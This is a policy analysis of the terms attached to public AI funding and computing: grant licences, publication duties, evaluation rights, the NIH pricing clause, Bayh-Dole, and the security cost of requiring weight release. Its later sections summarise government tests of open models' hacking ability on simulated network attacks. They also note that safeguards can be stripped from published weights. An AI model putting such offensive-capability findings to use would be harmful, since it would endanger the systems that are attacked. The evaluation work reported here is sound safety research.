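**Intellectual property.** The recipient owns what it produces. The government gets a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use the material "for the purpose of supporting other projects", and it can pass that licence on to others. The definition of "use" includes selling products that contain the material, which is hard to reconcile with that purpose. The licence covers more of an AI project than the US federal purpose licence does. It extends to databases, know-how, technology and systems that the recipient produces, so it applies to model weights whether or not they are copyrightable. The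 agreement doesn't require the recipient to hand over a copy, so if DSIT wanted a funded model's weights, it would need to list them among the project's agreed outputs.

The agreement does not require recipients to publish, and it has no general requirement that they get approval before publishing. Recipients may spend grant money on publishing their results, and they must acknowledge the funding. According to the clarification document, funders set any limits on publication case by case. The document advises recipients to check with their funder or their research sponsor (the institute scientist assigned to the project) before releasing anything.

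Recipients must keep the government's confidential information secret. The definition of confidential information includes information that "the Parties" develop during the project, but the duty applies only to information belonging to the government. A university can therefore publish its own findings. If the research sponsor contributes an idea during a monthly call, that idea might belong to the government, so it is less clear whether the university could publish it. DSIT can share a recipient's confidential information with any government department, and with its contractors if they promise to protect it. It can also publish the agreement, apart from confidential passages.

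Recipients report on their progress every month and are normally paid in arrears. DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, can have access to documents, premises and staff for up to seven years after the grant ends. This access is wide, but it is meant for checking how the recipient spent the money and whether it kept to the agreement. An auditor could ask for the invoice for a training run but would have no clear right to test the resulting model.

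**Termination.** Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice and without giving a reason. After a default, DSIT can also suspend payments or demand repayment of the whole grant. Defaults include unsatisfactory progress "in the Authority's opinion" and a change of ownership that raises national security concerns. If DSIT considers a problem fixable, it must give the recipient a chance to fix it. This part of the published template is hard to follow because many of its cross-references point to a "paragraph 0" that does not exist.

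The agreement has no evaluation clause. Many of the projects would not need one, because a proof or a paper on research methods produces no model to test. But some teams will train or alter models, and a short clause could apply only to them. Unlike most funders, DSIT already has the technical staff to use such a clause.

The AI Security Institute's smaller schemes seem to follow the same approach. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that awards up to £200,000 a project and expects recipients to submit progress reports and attend regular meetings.

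### Terms for using Isambard

Britain also supports AI research with computing time, under quite different conditions. AI safety research is one of the stated purposes of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Users click to accept the university's *Access Terms*, which form a contract with their institution.

| | Alignment Project grant | Isambard |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the results | The recipient | Whoever generates them |
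| Licence for the state | Irrevocable, and the state can pass it on | None in the access terms |
| Publication | No duty | Users must make all results freely available |
| Commercial use | Funded work must be non-commercial | Not allowed |
| Inspection | Accounts, documents, premises and staff | Information on how users have used the machine and on their material |
| Sanctions | Suspension, repayment or termination | Suspension or a closed account |

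UKRI's open-access policy doesn't cover teams that only use a public machine, but Isambard's own publication rule does. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the UKRI grant that paid for Isambard, requires users to undertake to pass on "useful results" to the public and others who could benefit. The terms don't specify a repository, licence or deadline, or make clear whether a model's weights count as a result. A team could therefore publish a paper, withhold the weights and still reasonably claim to have complied.

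The closest thing to an evaluation right is a duty to give information. Users must tell the university about their use and their "material" when it needs to check compliance, or when UKRI or the government requires the information. Material includes anything a user computes on the machine, so it covers a trained model. An official could therefore ask what a model was for and how the team trained it. The duty would be hard to read as requiring the team to let a tester use the model.

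Checking a publicly funded model afterwards may also be impossible, because the university does not back up users' files and the team could lose its own copy.

Computing awards can be worth more than the grants. The government has offered awards of 200,000 to 1,000,000 processor-hours for AI projects in science. At an assumed $2 an hour, the largest is worth $2 million, more than the Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1 million. Smaller firms can get up to 20,000 hours to develop AI products before they go on sale. The government seems to treat such work as research rather than commercial use, although Isambard's terms don't make that distinction.

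### Problems specific to safety research

Safety research, such as a better way to detect deception in a model, protects the public mainly when AI developers use it. One of the Alignment Project's five selection criteria is that research must be "actionable", with tangible outputs and a plan for sharing or applying the findings, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. But no developer has a duty to try the results or explain why it did not.

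Ownership can also slow adoption. DSIT's agreement does not stop a university from later selling one AI company exclusive rights to a safety method. The government's licence would allow it to share the method with others, but officials would have to notice and act. The usual argument for exclusive rights is that they help recover the cost of development. That argument is weak for a monitoring technique that a developer can test soon after reading about it, so a funder could reasonably forbid exclusive licences for safety methods. Such a ban would be harder to impose on for-profit recipients, which may receive venture capital in return for shares instead of a grant. Their investors will expect them to sell what they develop.

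Some safety results also help attackers. A team that wants to block a way around a model's refusals usually has to reproduce it first, and the Alignment Project accepts proposals on new threats. Isambard's terms make no exception for dangerous findings, so a team that withheld one would break the letter of its contract. The team could argue that the duty to publish exists for "wider societal benefit", which publishing instructions for misuse would not serve. DSIT's agreement does not require publication, but it has no procedure for deciding what to withhold. Written criteria for reviewing hazardous results before publication would help under both agreements.

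AI companies also pay for part of the programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the first round, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the other supporters. In October 2026 the government announced a biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to the EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

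This money pays for research that might not happen otherwise, and it brings in companies that could adopt the results. But the same companies make the models that the institute tests, and it needs their consent to do so. Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria. A company could favour proposals that would improve its product over those likely to expose an embarrassing fault, without outsiders knowing. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The institute checks for conflicts of interest, and a panel that excludes the research sponsors assesses the full applications.

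A public funder could also require its private partners to stay out of scoring any proposal that tests their own models, have no veto over publication, and let the programme publish which funder paid for which project. It could require them to provide access to their models as well. The Alignment Project offers recipients credits for using commercial models through an interface, but a researcher who studies deception may need more, such as a version without safeguards or a record of the model's internal activity. For much safety research, the most useful evaluation right would be one that a company grants to the researcher.

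### Evaluation rights or open weights

Evaluation rights might give the public most of the accountability that open weights provide, and there is good reason to think they carry much less risk. Testers who use an interface never hold the weights. Giving the weights to one secure institute creates another place from which someone could steal them, but publishing them gives them to everyone.

The claim about accountability is weaker, because anyone can test an open-weight model without permission for as long as copies exist. The AI Security Institute tested two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and didn't need the developers' agreement to run the tests or publish the result. It found that the models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

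Independent testers also look for different things. A security institute will check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it probably won't check whether the model gets children's drug doses wrong or misreads Latvian contracts. If only one government body has the right to evaluate a model, it may test a few risks thoroughly and leave the rest untested. An evaluation right also provides none of the other benefits of open weights, such as a hospital's freedom to adapt a model or run it on its own machines.

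Critics also object that evaluation rights serve the state rather than the public. They have good grounds in the case of the US framework, under which officials see the models early but the public sees neither the rules nor the findings. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly names one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and shuts out the other.

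OpenAI argues that the federal government has resources no company can match, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons, and secure computers. This is a good reason to have a government tester for weapons risks, though it comes from a company that would have to follow the resulting rules. It does not justify secret rules, because an agency can keep its test questions classified while publishing which models it covers, how long a test may take and what happens after a failure.

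A grant is a better place for an evaluation right than the US framework, because the recipient can read the terms before it accepts the money. But under an agreement like DSIT's, a funder that disliked a team's findings could end the grant on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. An evaluation clause should therefore limit the funder to the consequences listed in the clause and prevent it from ending the grant during a test or an appeal.

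The right to test a model could also extend beyond the government. In the drug-interaction example, the funder could let another university, a patients' group and a foreign regulator test the model on the same terms as the institute. If ten such groups asked 30,000 questions each, producing the answers would cost the university running the model about $600. Checking them all would take pharmacists 5,000 hours, and the funder would probably have to pay for most of that.

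## Whether conditions drive recipients away

An evaluation clause has no effect if the recipient turns down the money. Universities raised this concern about the 2023 march-in proposal but could only predict how companies would react. NIH has some evidence, because it put a price condition in its research agreements with companies from 1989 to 1995 and counted the agreements it signed each year.

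### A simple model of the decision

A recipient should accept public support if it is worth more than the conditions cost. Some of the cost is certain, such as paying lawyers and keeping records. The rest depends on whether the funder ever uses its rights. The recipient accepts if

S > C + p × L

where S is the value of the support, C is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that the funder uses its right, and L is what the recipient loses if that happens.

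Suppose a funder offers $3 million of computing time to train a medical model. In return, it may license the model to a competitor if the recipient overcharges public hospitals. These invented figures compare two applicants:

| | University start-up | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the support (S) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cost of compliance (C) | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of a forced licence (p) | 5% | 5% |
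| Loss if it happens (L) | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Expected cost (C + p × L) | $1.15 million | $100.5 million |
| Decision | Accepts | Refuses |
| Highest chance it would tolerate | About 14% | About 0.13% |

The frontier company's medical model is a version of its main product, so a competitor that received the medical model would have most of the main product too. The company has so much to lose that it would refuse the funding even if it put the chance of a forced licence at 1 in 500.

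The company might accept a narrower right. Suppose the funder's right covers only a smaller, separate model that the company trains on the public machine and values at $40 million. The expected cost falls to $2.5 million, and the company accepts, without the funder paying more or weakening the duty.

The value of the support depends on the recipient's alternatives. A company with plenty of cash can rent the same computing time for $3 million, so the offer is worth $3 million to it. A start-up that would otherwise have to pay for the time by selling shares it expects to be worth $6 million would value the offer at $6 million.

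The chance p is the recipient's own guess. A funder can still lose applicants over a vague clause it never means to use, because the applicants' lawyers have to plan for the worst reading.

The public may also lose less from a refusal than it appears to. If the frontier company builds the medical model with its own money, hospitals still get a model, though without the price protection, and the funder can spend the $3 million on someone else. The public loses most when nobody does the work after a refusal.

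### NIH's reasonable-pricing clause

NIH's clause was a response to the price of AZT, the first HIV drug. AZT went on sale in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year, although scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had helped develop it. In 1989 NIH's parent agency adopted a pricing clause for exclusive licences and cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). In a CRADA, a company and a federal laboratory can both contribute staff and materials to joint research, but only the company can contribute money.

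The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs, and the company might have to supply evidence of that relationship. But NIH's model licence stated that the government could not "set or dictate prices". The clause applied only where NIH licensed an invention exclusively. It never applied to the more than $7 billion a year that NIH spent on grants and other outside research, according to KEI's *Pricing of Drugs Developed with Public Funds* (1994).

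Harold Varmus, NIH's director, dropped the clause on 11 April 1995. He said it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without an offsetting public benefit. The counts below come from NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics*. The last column divides the number of standard agreements by NIH's budget, using figures that James Love of KEI compiled.

| Fiscal year | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total | Standard CRADAs per $1 billion of NIH budget |
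|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10 | – | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1988 | 20 | – | 20 | 3.0 |
| 1989 (clause begins) | 42 | – | 42 | 5.9 |
| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 | 4.2 |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 | 3.1 |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 | 3.4 |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 | 2.8 |
| 1995 (clause ends) | 32 | – | 32 | 2.8 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 | 3.7 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 | 2.5 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 | 3.1 |
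| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 | 3.1 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 | 1.9 |

Conservatives for Property Rights, an advocacy group opposed to price conditions, told NIST in 2021 that the total number of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) at NIH fell after 1989 and rose sharply as soon as the agency removed its pricing clause. Love (2021) replied in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* that the increase came from materials CRADAs, which NIH introduced in 1996. Love considers these a new name for the simpler contracts laboratories already used to exchange research materials. NIH signed 32 standard CRADAs in 1997, the same number as in 1995.

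Love is right about the jump, but the standard agreements increased a little. Their average rose roughly 20%, from about 33 a year in 1989–1995 to about 40 a year in 1996–2000. NIH's budget grew faster, so the number of agreements per billion dollars of budget fell from 3.6 to 2.8. The budget is a rough measure, since most of it goes to universities and not to the NIH laboratories that sign CRADAs. The clause also coincided with a slump in the biotechnology industry, whose share index halved between the end of 1992 and the end of 1994. If the clause reduced the number of standard agreements, the effect was probably small.

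The counts can't show which companies stayed away. Pink Sheet reported at the time that Merck was understood to have told NIH it would not sign any CRADA with the clause, and that Pfizer was having it removed from an agreement as a precondition for taking part. At a 1994 meeting, an official in NIH's licensing office said that the number of agreements had been stable since 1989 but that no one could conclude from this that the clause had no effect, according to BioWorld's *The reasonable pricing clause controversy*. In the model, too, the clause is most likely to deter companies with the most valuable products, because they lose the most if the government questions a price. NIH could have kept signing about 30 agreements a year while losing some of the partners it most wanted.

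The materials CRADAs may also reflect a real change in companies' willingness to share. NIH scientists had complained that some companies would not provide research materials, even outside a CRADA, because they were wary of the clause. If so, some of the 121 materials agreements in 1997 covered exchanges that companies would have refused three years earlier. Confirming this would require counts of the older material-transfer contracts before and after 1995.

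KEI found the industry's alarm strange because companies had long argued that the government contributed little to new drugs, so a clause that applied only when the government was directly involved should have affected few of them. But the clause covered the price of the whole product, however small the government's contribution. A company that had spent $200 million on a drug could reasonably worry about accepting the clause in return for a few months of help from an NIH laboratory.

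The public gained almost nothing in return. By 1995, companies had brought six products to market from CRADAs, but the pricing clause had not applied to any of them because none had an exclusive licence. NIH also had no staff with expertise in judging prices. Members of its 1994 panels suggested alternatives, including keeping the clause only for "breakthrough" drugs with no substitute and asking companies for plans to make products accessible (NIH, 1994).

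NIH adopted the second idea three decades later, in the access plans it has required since 1 October 2025. That policy will be the next test of whether conditions drive recipients away. NIH granted 41 exclusive commercial patent licences in fiscal year 2021, then 20, 13, 20 and 14 in the four years before the policy began. With so few licences, a moderate fall caused by the policy would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

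### What Bayh-Dole shows

The Bayh-Dole Act is a much larger test of whether people accept conditions, since the government gets a free licence to every invention the Act covers and may be able to march in. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) found that from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, recipients gave up ownership of about 21% of the useful inventions they made with federal money and kept the rest. These recipients had already taken the money, so the figure doesn't count anyone who stayed away. Some of the 21% must also be inventions that weren't worth the cost of a patent.

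Fossum, who wrote *I helped invent the smartphone camera* (2026), led the team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that put a camera on a single chip. In the 1990s he co-founded Photobit to sell it. The California Institute of Technology owned the patents under Bayh-Dole and gave Photobit an exclusive licence. Fossum writes that this gave the company the assurance it needed to attract investors. Manufacturers now make about 7 billion such sensors a year.

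Fossum warns against proposals to give agencies a greater role in licensing. But his investors put money into Photobit more than a decade after the march-in right became law, so they were willing to accept a remote risk. His point about stability is stronger, because an investor can price a known condition much more easily than one that an agency might add halfway through.

Defenders of the Act also cite its economic results:

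| Period | Estimate | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2020 | Up to $1.9 trillion in gross output, $1 trillion in GDP and 6.5 million jobs | AUTM and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization |
| 2021–2025 | Up to $577 billion in gross output, $288 billion in GDP and more than 1 million jobs | Bayh-Dole Coalition |
| 1996–2025 | About $3.3 trillion in output | Bayh-Dole Coalition |

AUTM, the association of university licensing offices, gives the first estimate in *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026). Palmer (2026) reports the other two in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*. The Bayh-Dole Coalition exists to defend the Act, and AUTM's members work in the system the Act created.

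The estimates for the first two periods add up to about $2.5 trillion, $800 billion less than the estimate for the whole period, so the method or the price basis must have changed between estimates. Gross output also gives a high figure because it counts a component twice, once when its maker sells it and again as part of the finished product.

The data come from a voluntary survey of universities, and missing answers make some of its totals too low. The Coalition's report treats its own figures as a likely underestimate. The *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, compares the survey's count of 6,074 university patents in 2023 with 6,612 in patent office records.

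A more serious problem is that these figures count all the results of university licensing, including those that would have happened without the Act. According to the Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impact of the Bayh Dole Act and Academic Technology Transfer* (2026), universities signed 10,277 licences and options in 2025 and helped launch more than 1,050 start-ups, but nobody can observe how many there would have been under the old rules.

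Economists have tried to estimate this from the Act's early years. In *The growth of patenting and licensing by U.S. universities*, Mowery, Nelson and colleagues studied the University of California and Stanford, which were already active in patenting before 1980, and Columbia, which became active only afterwards. They concluded that the Act was only one of several causes of the growth in university patenting and licensing. The others included a 1980 Supreme Court ruling that inventors could patent living organisms, Congress's creation of a specialist court for patent appeals in 1982, and the rapid growth of biotechnology.

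Even the 28,000 idle patents are weaker evidence than they look. Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor, pointed out in 1996 that many came from defence contractors that could have kept ownership but chose not to. Contractors would usually have kept inventions they thought worth developing, so the government mostly held the ones they didn't. Sampat (2003) considers the intellectual case for the Act weak and its effect on social welfare an open question.

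The Act persuaded more universities to patent their inventions. Mowery and Ziedonis, in *Numbers, Quality, and Entry*, found that later patents rarely cited the newcomers' patents as often or as widely as those of experienced universities. In other work with Sampat, they found no decline in the quality of university patents, according to Pacific Standard's *Campus Research Back to Basics*. The newcomers may have needed time to learn which inventions to patent.

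These findings weaken the claim that a stricter condition would undo trillions of dollars of growth, though they don't show that it would be harmless. They also matter less for AI. A survey that the National Academies discuss found that research managers in the drug industry valued university patents and licences more highly than managers in other industries, who gave more weight to publications, conferences, consulting and informal contact. A company that learns about a training method from a paper loses nothing if the funder limits exclusive licences.

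### Taking money instead of access

A funder could ask for a share of the earnings and leave the recipient in control of the technology. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the government take half the profit from university patents, arguing that anyone who fully funds a business expects a return. Zhang reports that NIST then issued a funding call under which recipients may have to share revenue with the Commerce Department.

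Lutnick said that the government's share of universities' royalties would help pay for Social Security. Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn* cites an estimate by ITIF, a think tank, that half of those royalties would be $1.35 billion, enough for less than half a day of Social Security. ITIF compares this with the $33 billion a year in federal taxes that it attributes to university research parks. Most of that tax revenue would continue if the government took a share of royalties, but a fall of about 4% would cancel the gain.

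The proposal would probably not drive universities away from federal research, since the $1.35 billion is about 2% of the roughly $60 billion of federal money they spend on research and development each year. But the proposal could drive them away from licensing, which many already do at a loss. A university that keeps only half of a small licensing income has less reason to pay staff to find companies for its inventions, so the public could collect a share of fewer products. A university that had to hand over half might also bargain harder to make up the difference. *Universities*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that universities already pursue patent revenue in ways that work against the Act's aim of getting inventions into use.

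NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already earn royalties on inventions the government owns. They collected about $1.03 billion in fiscal year 2025, nearly as much as Lutnick's plan would raise from all the country's universities combined. This income is unpredictable, and was only $63 million in 2020.

Bayh-Dole does not provide for revenue sharing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Branch Focus on Federally Funded Inventions* (2025). Mondaq's *Is the Government's Claim to University Patent Royalties a Better Deal* describes two legal routes to it. Agencies could write standard royalty terms into new awards, which might take decades to pay, or Congress could pass a narrow amendment.

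In a 2026 essay, Thomas Woodson proposes charging the companies instead of the universities. Under his plan, the 20% tier might begin at $500 million a year in revenue, and the government's claim would end when the original patents expired. The money could go into a "science dividend" fund for research, shared laboratories or payments to taxpayers.

In the model, the size of the share matters. Suppose the start-up from the earlier example has a 10% chance of making $100 million in profit. A 7% share would cost it $700,000 on average, less than the forced licence would cost. A 50% share would cost $5 million, more than the computing time is worth, so the start-up would refuse.

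Woodson's plan would need changes for AI. A trained model may have no patent whose expiry could end the claim, so the agreement would need a fixed term. A share of net profits may bring in nothing for years, because AI companies often run at a loss to train the next model. A share of revenue is easier to check, but companies would owe it even while losing money.

Dean Baker, replying to Woodson in *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), argues that profit-sharing leaves the main problem in place. He thinks patent monopolies encourage drug companies to mislead doctors about safety and to direct research towards whatever is profitable. He would have the government pay for development and clinical trials as well, then let anyone make the drug from the day of approval, at a price close to 90% below the monopoly price. The savings to public health programmes could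 soon cover the extra cost.

Baker's approach also removes most of the risk of driving recipients away, because researchers are paid in full and do not need exclusive rights to recover their costs. The Swiss universities that built Apertus worked roughly this way. The approach becomes expensive for frontier models, which need replacing far more often than drugs do. Allen, who runs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, opposes both approaches and calls running federal research like a government venture fund "a profoundly bad idea".

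New York City has found universities willing to share revenue. In October 2026 it awarded New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum technology laboratory, to which the university will add $255 million. The city gets seats on the laboratory's executive board and a share of revenue from technologies developed there (Custer, 2026, *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer*). A month later Vanderbilt University agreed to share revenue from inventions at two new laboratories over ten years, in return for $15.8 million that it will match.

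New York University agreed to these terms although the city was paying only about a tenth of the cost. Both projects were in Manhattan, where the universities had their own reasons to build, so the same offer might fail with a company that could work anywhere. Custer notes that revenue sharing is common in universities' deals with charities and state agencies, which suggests that universities object less to sharing revenue than to the size of the share.

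The federal government has also taken shares in companies. In August 2025 it converted about $8.9 billion of awards to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of roughly 10%. Holding shares avoids disputes over which profits came from which grant. But a government that pays the market price for shares offers no subsidy, so a company with other investors has no particular reason to accept public-interest terms as well. Converting an existing grant discourages participation more, because Intel had applied for a grant and later applicants have to consider that their terms could change too.

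Companies and investors can also adapt to conditions without refusing them. Crowell & Moring advises companies that license federally funded inventions to negotiate royalties that fall if the government marches in, and to require the university to pass on any notice that the university has broken the rules. The lower royalties shift part of the company's expected loss to the university.

### Bargaining power in AI

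Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion from investors, and OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment later that month. The largest public offers are small by comparison. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million per company, less than 1% of Anthropic's round. South Korea's whole frontier project, at about $3.5 billion, is about an eighth of that round. For companies this large, most research grants would not cover the cost of negotiating a difficult condition.

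| Recipient | Public support on offer | Main alternative | Funder's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group | Up to 1 million processor-hours in Britain | Small grants, or credits from AI companies | Strong |
| Small AI company | 2 million processor-hours and €250,000 in the EU's first competition | Selling shares | Strong before the training run, weaker later |
| Company in a country short of chips | A share of 10,000 processors in South Korea's planned project | Renting abroad, or waiting | Strong while the shortage lasts |
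| Frontier AI company | Up to $200 million in US defence agreements | Private investment in the billions | Weak, except as a customer |

Academic groups have few other sources of funding, so a funder can ask a great deal of them, including open publication, deposited weights and tests before release. But their researchers can leave for leading AI companies, which pay salaries a university can't match. A funder that adds months of paperwork to each project gives the best researchers another reason to go. The most suitable conditions for this group, such as automatic deposit of code and weights, take little of a scientist's time.

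Small companies accept openness conditions when they lack computing time, as the European and Korean competitions showed. They are more wary of terms that could deter later investors. A start-up that promises to release one named model can still sell its next one. But if it gives the state a claim on everything it ever derives from that model, every future investor will have to work out what the claim is worth.

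A shortage of chips can make public computing worth far more than its rental price. At $2 an hour, 2 million processor-hours are worth $4 million to a company that can rent them elsewhere. If it can't get them elsewhere at any price, they are worth as much as the project that needs them. If that is $15 million, and the compliance cost and possible loss are the same as for the start-up in the first example, the company would accept even a 70% chance of a forced licence. But if the government uses the shortage to impose conditions that are too strict, the company may move abroad, or stop cooperating once chips become easier to buy. The government may also depend on the same foreign suppliers for its own machines.

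Frontier companies need a different kind of offer. Governments are large customers and have things these companies can't easily buy, such as classified information about weapons. Regeneron's 2026 price concession came from negotiations over what the government pays for medicines, and an AI company may likewise accept terms in a large purchasing contract that it would reject in a research grant. But such a contract mostly protects the government as a user, so it would need explicit terms to benefit the public.

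In safety research, the government often needs the company more than the company needs the grant, because a university team can't study the most capable models without access to them. A funder that demanded a licence to the company's weights would probably end up with no project. The company would lose little by giving the team six months of access and promising not to block publication, unless the team found something embarrassing, and the public would most want to know about those findings.

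## The security cost of required release

When a recipient decides whether to accept a condition, it considers only the burden on itself. A duty to publish model weights can also harm people outside the agreement, because anyone, including criminals, can download the model.

### How weights differ from a paper

No one can take back a published paper or a released model, since other people keep copies. But someone who reads a paper on software flaws still has to find a flaw and write the attack, while a capable model can do much of that work for a person who would not understand the paper.

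A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious requests, ban a user, fix a weak safeguard or shut the model down. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. Users can remove the built-in safeguards, and no one can monitor a copy on a private machine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this loss of control makes every step before release more important.

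A release duty in a funding agreement moves the decision earlier still, to the signing of the agreement, perhaps a year before training ends, when no one knows what the model will be able to do. A developer without this duty can test the finished model and change its mind. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published them on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A recipient required to publish within 60 days could also have waited two weeks, but it could not have decided against release.

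### Marginal risk

The security risk of publishing a model is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts both closed models and other technologies among those alternatives. A model that explains how to write a scam email may be harmful, but publishing it adds almost no risk if a hundred free models already do the same.

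A simple formula gives the added harm of a required release:

H = h × T

Here h is the harm per month that people would do with the model beyond what they would do with the best tools already available. T is the number of months before an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway. After that, the harm would have happened even without the required release.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. They compare three funded models, one of which is weaker overall than the best open models but better than any of them at Latvian.

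| | Trails the best open models | Trails, but is best at Latvian | Leads the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra harm per month (h) | $100,000 | $50,000, from fraud in Latvian | $5 million |
| Months until an equal open model (T) | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| Added harm (H) | $0 | $900,000 | $30 million |

For the first model, T is zero because an equally capable open model already exists. The second model shows that "equally capable" has to refer to the ability relevant to the harm, since a model can score below others on every general test and still be better than them at one specific task.

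The benefits of release, like its security cost, last only as long as the model's advantage over other open models. If another open model would have served Latvian hospitals just as well in 18 months, the funder can take credit for only 18 months of better service. A model that trails other open models at every task is safe to release largely because it offers few people anything new, though researchers may still learn a lot from its published training data.

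T, the funded model's lead in months over other open models, depends on how close it is to the best closed models. Suppose open models usually reach a given level seven months after closed models do. A funded model three months behind the closed frontier would then be about four months ahead of other open models, so T would be about four. If it were nine months behind, other open models would already have reached its level, and T would be zero.

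### Problems with the formula

Other developers could copy the released model's design or train on its answers, and so release a more capable open model sooner. If the leading model in the example made a successor arrive two months early, and that successor added $8 million of harm a month, the release would cause another $16 million of harm. The release could also reduce harm if it gave a rival less reason to publish a more capable model.

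Each developer can also use the formula to excuse its own release. Suppose six companies hold equally dangerous models, and each expects one of the others to publish within a month. Each calculates that its own release would add only a month of harm, so all six publish and cause harm that would not have happened if they had all refused.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If fifteen releases each raised monthly harm by 5%, it would more than double (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), although no single release would have looked important. To guard against this, the *International AI Safety Report* recommends first setting a stable limit on total risk and then comparing marginal risk with that limit.

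A monthly average is useful for frequent harms such as fraud but much less so for rare disasters. A 1-in-100,000 chance per month of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 million a month, twice the figure for the leading model in the table. No one can measure such a chance, so an estimate of h that includes biological weapons depends mostly on a judgement about that probability.

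The value of h is not fixed either. Better defences can lower it, since attackers cannot exploit a flaw that everyone has patched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups, but it finds little evidence yet on how well they work against AI-enabled harm.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The date when an equally capable open model would have appeared is a guess, usually based on the lag between open and closed models. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open model, finding the earliest closed model with the same score and counting the months between them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60,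 and this method can't predict when an open model will reach that score.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how far open models lag behind the frontier several times, most recently for hacking, in a study listed on its *Open-weight models*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag for one model, as described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

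| Source | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's 2026 test | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
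| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The gap between public and private tests probably arises because some training data contain the public questions, so the private results are likely a better guide to what a model can do. In the example of the leading model, a three-month lag would mean $15 million of added harm and a ten-month lag would mean $50 million, so the choice of test matters as much as most other assumptions.

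### Government tests of hacking ability

UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The open models' safeguards rarely got in the way.

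Open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

The next open model, Kimi K3, was noticeably better. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released it in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small, badly protected systems.

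GLM-5.3 went further a month later. Z.ai reported that the model's score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 independently and also found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

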